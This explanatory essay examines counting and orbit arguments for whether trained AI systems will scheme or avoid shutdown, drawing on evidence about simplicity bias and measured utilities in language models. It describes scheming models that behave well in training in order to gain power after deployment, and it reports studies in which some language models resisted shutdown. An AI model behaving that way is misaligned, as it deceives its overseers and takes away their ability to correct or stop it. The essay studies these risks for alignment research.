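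Turner's reservations concern the premises that connect the proofs to trained networks, not the proofs themselves. Other researchers can assess those premises without relying on his change of mind. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise makes prediction depend on what is known about an agent's final goals.

### An orbit version of the argument for scheming

Turner's 2024 essay mainly targeted a different counting argument, about scheming models, which behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming includes the argument that a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a scheming model can earn it with almost any long-term goal. On this argument, there are "more" scheming models that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

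This argument contains no permutations. An orbit version would need a set of goals that all fit the training and that permutations can still turn into one another. Krakovna and Kramar's construction does not provide one because it treats the new situation as cut off from training, whereas a schemer behaves well in training because it expects that behaviour to lead to something it wants after training.

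A small model shows what would be required. Suppose an agent in training can do its task or misbehave. If it misbehaves, developers retrain it. If it does the task, they deploy it, and it can then bring about any one of N long-term outcomes. Each possible goal gives reward 1 to a single result and 0 to the others:

| What the agent wants | What it does in training | Fits the training? | Number of goals |
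|---|---|---|---|
| To complete the task | The task | Yes | 1 |
| One of the long-term outcomes | The task, in order to be deployed | Yes | N |
| To be retrained | Misbehaves | No | 1 |

Training breaks the full symmetry, because swapping the task with retraining produces a goal that does not fit training. But swapping task completion with any long-term outcome still produces a goal that fits. If all N of these outcomes require power that people would not willingly give the agent, scheming goals outnumber the task goal by N to one.

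The symmetry holds only if the agent understands that it is in training, plans far enough ahead to care about deployment, and expects good behaviour to lead to deployment. If a misbehaving agent could also reach some of the long-term outcomes, goals aimed at those outcomes might not fit the training. The size of N also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, as in the Dreamland example.

The goals also need to be about equally likely, and they may not be. An agent that wants to complete the task can just do it, while a schemer must also work out why doing the task serves its long-term aim, so training might well find the direct motive first. If N is 1,000 but each scheming goal is only one ten-thousandth as likely as the task goal, the guaranteed odds of a scheming goal are one to ten. A different learning process might favour long-term goals, which could make the odds far higher.

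*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relies on what training reinforces instead of assuming that all goals are equally likely. It argues that a model with far-reaching misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the resulting high reward would reinforce those goals. This explains how such goals could survive training once a model had them. A model that wanted only to do the task would also earn high reward, so we still need to know which motive training is more likely to produce.

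In his essay, Turner endorses the objection that counting functions would wrongly predict that networks almost never generalise, since most functions that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers on new ones. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* responded that people associated with counting arguments, such as the researcher Evan Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that this kind of count is invalid and said his own arguments were about parameter settings, or about a simplicity prior over programs.

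Counting parameter settings is closer to what training does, since training adjusts parameters and many settings can produce the same behaviour. An orbit argument about parameters would need a permutation that turns a model with the intended goal into a scheming model that training is about as likely to reach. The familiar permutations of a network's parameters do not do this. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the network's behaviour, so it cannot turn one goal into another.

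## Evidence on whether training treats permuted goals alike

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the learned goal is drawn uniformly from those that fit the training, which Thorstad calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. To test this assumption, researchers could train many agents on one reward function, each from different random starting parameters, and then put them in a new situation that shows what they learned to pursue. If the assumption is correct, permuted versions of a goal that fit the training equally well should turn up about equally often. In the small example with a shutdown state, Off, and two rooms, X and Y, about a third of the agents should value Off most, about a third X, and about a third Y. To test Turner and Tadepalli's claims about retargetability, researchers could also train agents on every permutation of a reward function and count how many avoid shutdown.

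Nobody seems to have published either experiment. The first would be hard to interpret, because an agent that walks into X might value X itself or have learned to go through doors. The closest evidence comes from measurements of which functions neural networks learn and which outcomes language models choose when asked.

### Permuting the inputs of a function

A Boolean function of seven bits outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 2^7 = 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones. If we treat the strings as states and the outputs as rewards, it is a reward function with only two reward values. An orbit under permutations of the 128 inputs consists of all the functions with the same number of ones. The largest orbit contains the functions with 64 ones, and its size is

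128! / (64! × 64!) ≈ 2.4 × 10^37.

The probability that a network with random parameters computes each function is a prior over functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that this prior favours simple functions in many kinds of network. It matters here whether the prior gives members of the same orbit similar probabilities.

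Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied the perceptron, one of the simplest networks. It multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Suppose there are only two bits and we draw both weights independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Six functions have two ones:

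| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
| Copy the second bit | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| Output 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| The three functions that output 1 for 00 | various | 0 each |

The perceptron copies the first bit only when its first weight is positive and its second is negative (probability 1/4), and the first is larger in magnitude (probability 1/2). Swapping the inputs 01 and 11 turns this function into "output 1 if exactly one bit is 1", which no choice of weights can produce.

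For seven bits, Mingard and colleagues prove that each number of ones from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. They also found unequal probabilities among functions with 47 ones and among functions with 64 ones, in some cases with a clear bias towards simple functions.

We can calculate one of these probabilities exactly if the weights are uniform between −1 and 1. To copy the last bit, the perceptron needs six negative weights and a positive last weight larger than their combined size. The signs are right with probability 1/128 and the sizes with probability 1/7!, or 1/5,040. The functions with 64 ones have a total probability of 1/128, so this one function has 1/5,040 of that total, nearly 5 × 10^33 times an equal share. Mingard and colleagues found that normally distributed weights favour simple functions within a class even more than uniform weights do.

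Part of this inequality only reflects the perceptron's limits, because it cannot express most members of the orbit at all.

### A test for larger networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoid that problem by using a ten-layer network that can express every Boolean function of seven bits. They sampled its parameters 10^8 times and found that a function's probability falls roughly as 2^(−C), where C measures how hard its list of outputs is to compress. The probabilities vary over about 38 orders of magnitude. Increasing the spread of the random weights weakens this bias toward simple functions, but even with a wide spread, they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

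However, these figures cover all functions together, and a prior can be this unequal and still be exchangeable. Suppose a prior gives each of the 129 possible numbers of ones the same total probability and divides it equally within each orbit. The function that always outputs 0 is the only one in its orbit, so it is 2.4 × 10^37 times as likely as any function with 64 ones. The prior is still exchangeable because permuting the inputs leaves it unchanged.

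We can learn more from how well networks generalise. Suppose a learner with an exchangeable prior sees the outputs, each 0 or 1, for half of the inputs. It can learn how often the output is 1, but not which of the remaining inputs have that output, because every arrangement is equally likely. If half of the unseen outputs are 1, the function it learns will be wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average, however simple the true rule is. With ten equally common classes, the average error would be 90%.

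Real networks do much better. They reach low error rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten equally common classes, so training does not treat permuted functions alike.

Mingard and colleagues link this success to the bias towards simplicity. They trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 Boolean inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with the weakened bias made significantly more errors than networks with the full bias. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. When the target function was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

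This bias could come from the random starting parameters or from the training method. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested these explanations for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training networks. It compared how often training ends at a given function with how often random parameters produce that function, counting only parameters that fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely, so the prior set by random parameters largely determines which fitting function training finds.

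Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform draw, but the prior for the networks in these experiments is very unequal. These networks classify inputs, though, and Mingard and colleagues caution that training can add its own biases. They also expect that much of the progress in large language models comes from biases other than one toward simplicity.

### The comparison with overfitting

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used the success of generalisation to attack the counting argument for scheming. They argued that the same reasoning would predict overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

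*Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* counts the Boolean functions that fit a sample. The vast majority of them agree with the true function only at chance level on unseen inputs. With 64 unseen inputs, only about one in 26,000 of these functions gets at least 48 right. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the sample, a trained network would do this well about once in 26,000 attempts.

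Since trained networks rarely overfit this badly, Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are generally unsound. They blame the principle of indifference, and think that without it there is little reason to worry about scheming.

In terms of the n/K bound, the functions that overfit outnumber the others by a large n, but K is larger still.

Some defenders of the counting argument reply that expecting overfitting was reasonable for anyone who knew nothing about how networks learn, and that we have since learned that training favours functions that generalise. They add that dismissing scheming in the same way would require evidence that training favours other goals, which success at classifying photographs does not provide. I find this reply convincing, but it limits the counting argument to a starting point for people with very little information, which is weaker than a prediction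 about systems that researchers can study.

Another reply is that engineers had to find ways to avoid overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Mingard and colleagues' results partly support this. Widening the spread of the initial weights made their networks generalise worse, so good generalisation depends on engineers' choices. But ordinary networks had the helpful bias before any training, without a technique designed to prevent overfitting.

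An agent can also generalise well after learning the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin but could still run and jump through levels it had never seen.

### Simple goals can be harmful

We can't predict which simple function a network will learn just from knowing that it favours simple functions. Suppose the first of seven bits records whether a machine is running. One reward function gives 1 whenever the machine is running, and another gives 1 whenever it is off. Each gives 1 for 64 of the 128 possible settings of the bits and 0 for the rest, so they belong to the same orbit, and they are about equally simple.

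In many networks, a function and its negation are equally likely before training. If the weights and threshold of the output layer are drawn from distributions symmetric around zero, any set of values is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed, and reversing the signs turns one function into the other. Both functions may be vastly more likely than a typical member of their orbit, but a preference between them has to come from the training data or from some other bias.

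The failure of exchangeability supports only limited conclusions about shutdown, because the shutdown proofs use only certain swaps, and a network's probabilities can change under most permutations but stay the same under a few. In the two-bit perceptron, exchanging the two bits leaves every probability unchanged, but swapping the inputs 01 and 11 does not. The Boolean experiments don't show whether swapping shutdown with another state would change the probabilities.

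It is also hard to tell in advance which goals are simple for a network. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1 can be described in one sentence, and it too outputs 1 for 64 inputs. But changing any single bit changes its output. Mingard and colleagues (2019) cite a result that very wide networks favour functions whose outputs are robust to changes in the input, so this function should be much less likely than one that copies an input bit.

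Complex goals may also be likely as a group even if each one is improbable. *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that relatively few strings have very few or very many 1s, while exponentially many have a more even mixture. A distribution that favours individual strings with very few or very many 1s may still usually produce a more evenly mixed string.

Mingard and colleagues measured this balance. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions and, under the full bias, roughly halves the probability of each. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The same cancellation appeared in the bound for simplicity priors. Under the weakened bias, complex functions dominate. For instance, if each extra bit divided a function's probability by only 1.5, functions with 20 more bits of complexity would together be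 about 315 times as likely.

We would need similar measurements for goals before using simplicity to predict behaviour around shutdown. If the simplest goals were harmless and most of the complex ones favoured avoiding shutdown, a slightly stronger or weaker bias towards simplicity could change the forecast.

### Whether language models agree

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied something closer to goals. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They repeated each question, presented the outcomes in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

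Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome x as a normal random variable with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If one set of means and variances predicts most of the choices, the choices are close to a single consistent ranking.

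The fit was better for larger language models. For the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples showed circular preferences. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They suspect the models' overlapping training data causes this but did not test it.

Such agreement is evidence against one version of exchangeability. Suppose each model's utilities were a separate, independent draw from an exchangeable prior. Knowing how one model ranks the 500 outcomes would then tell us nothing about how the next model ranks them. To see how much two models would agree by chance, we can hold one list of utilities fixed and shuffle the other. Over N outcomes, the correlation averages 0 and has a standard deviation of

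1/√(N − 1),

which is about 0.045 for N = 500. Even a correlation of 0.3 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, so substantial agreement between models would be extremely unlikely.

The assumption of independence matters because models would agree perfectly if a single set of utilities were drawn from an exchangeable prior and every model acquired it from shared training data. Someone who had never seen a language model could still hold an exchangeable prior over what such models value. But anyone who has seen how current models rank the outcomes has reason to expect similar rankings from the next model trained on similar data, and can no longer treat all permutations as equally likely.

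Agreement between models does not tell us whether they favour or oppose shutdown, because they could all agree almost completely in either case. Suppose that two groups of models assign the same utilities to 499 outcomes but differ on one more, the model's own shutdown. One group places it three standard deviations above the mean utility, and the other places it three below. The correlation between the groups' utilities is still about 0.96.

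Mazeika and colleagues also scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. The utilities had a moderately positive relationship with non-coercive power, which did not change with scale. For coercive power, the relationship became strongly negative in larger models, though some capable models were exceptions.

Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The result is also weak evidence about exchangeability, because Gallow found that an agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to keep them too.

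One experiment bears on whether a reward function can represent a model's goal. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final outcomes. They checked whether a model's utilities for the starting situations matched the value of the outcomes likely to follow. The match was closer for larger models, and much worse when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This is some evidence that larger models' stated preferences between situations depend on what each situation is likely to lead to, as a reward function would require.

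### Stated preferences and behaviour

These studies measure preferences through forced choices. Even leading models sometimes pick the same letter, A or B, whichever outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference and count such cases as even splits, which makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. They also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable when the questions were translated, reworded or placed among software logs.

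Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested a more demanding change. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. For 50 outcomes, the order of the categories was broadly similar in every setting, but the order within categories often changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

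In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had the better "vibes" and which was more democratic. Changing the setting significantly changed the choices in 37% of 300 tests. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive, with 15 significant results out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33.

All five models' preferences shifted towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they had no task. The orbit argument depends on comparisons between particular outcomes, such as shutdown and a close alternative. A model's choice between those two can vary with what it is doing, even when its broad ranking of outcomes is stable and shows that permuted utilities are not equally likely.

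Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but this still tests only answers to questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, yet the paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher, and the power-seeking argument depends on goals that guide action.

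*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that recent models differed substantially in how often they avoided shutdown, and Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported rates of up to 97% in some cases. These tests measure behaviour, so they do not identify which goal, if any, produced it. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and not to self-preservation. A model that had learned to finish its task whatever else happened could avoid shutdown as often as one whose goal was drawn uniformly at random, so a high rate does not show whether training treats permuted goals alike.
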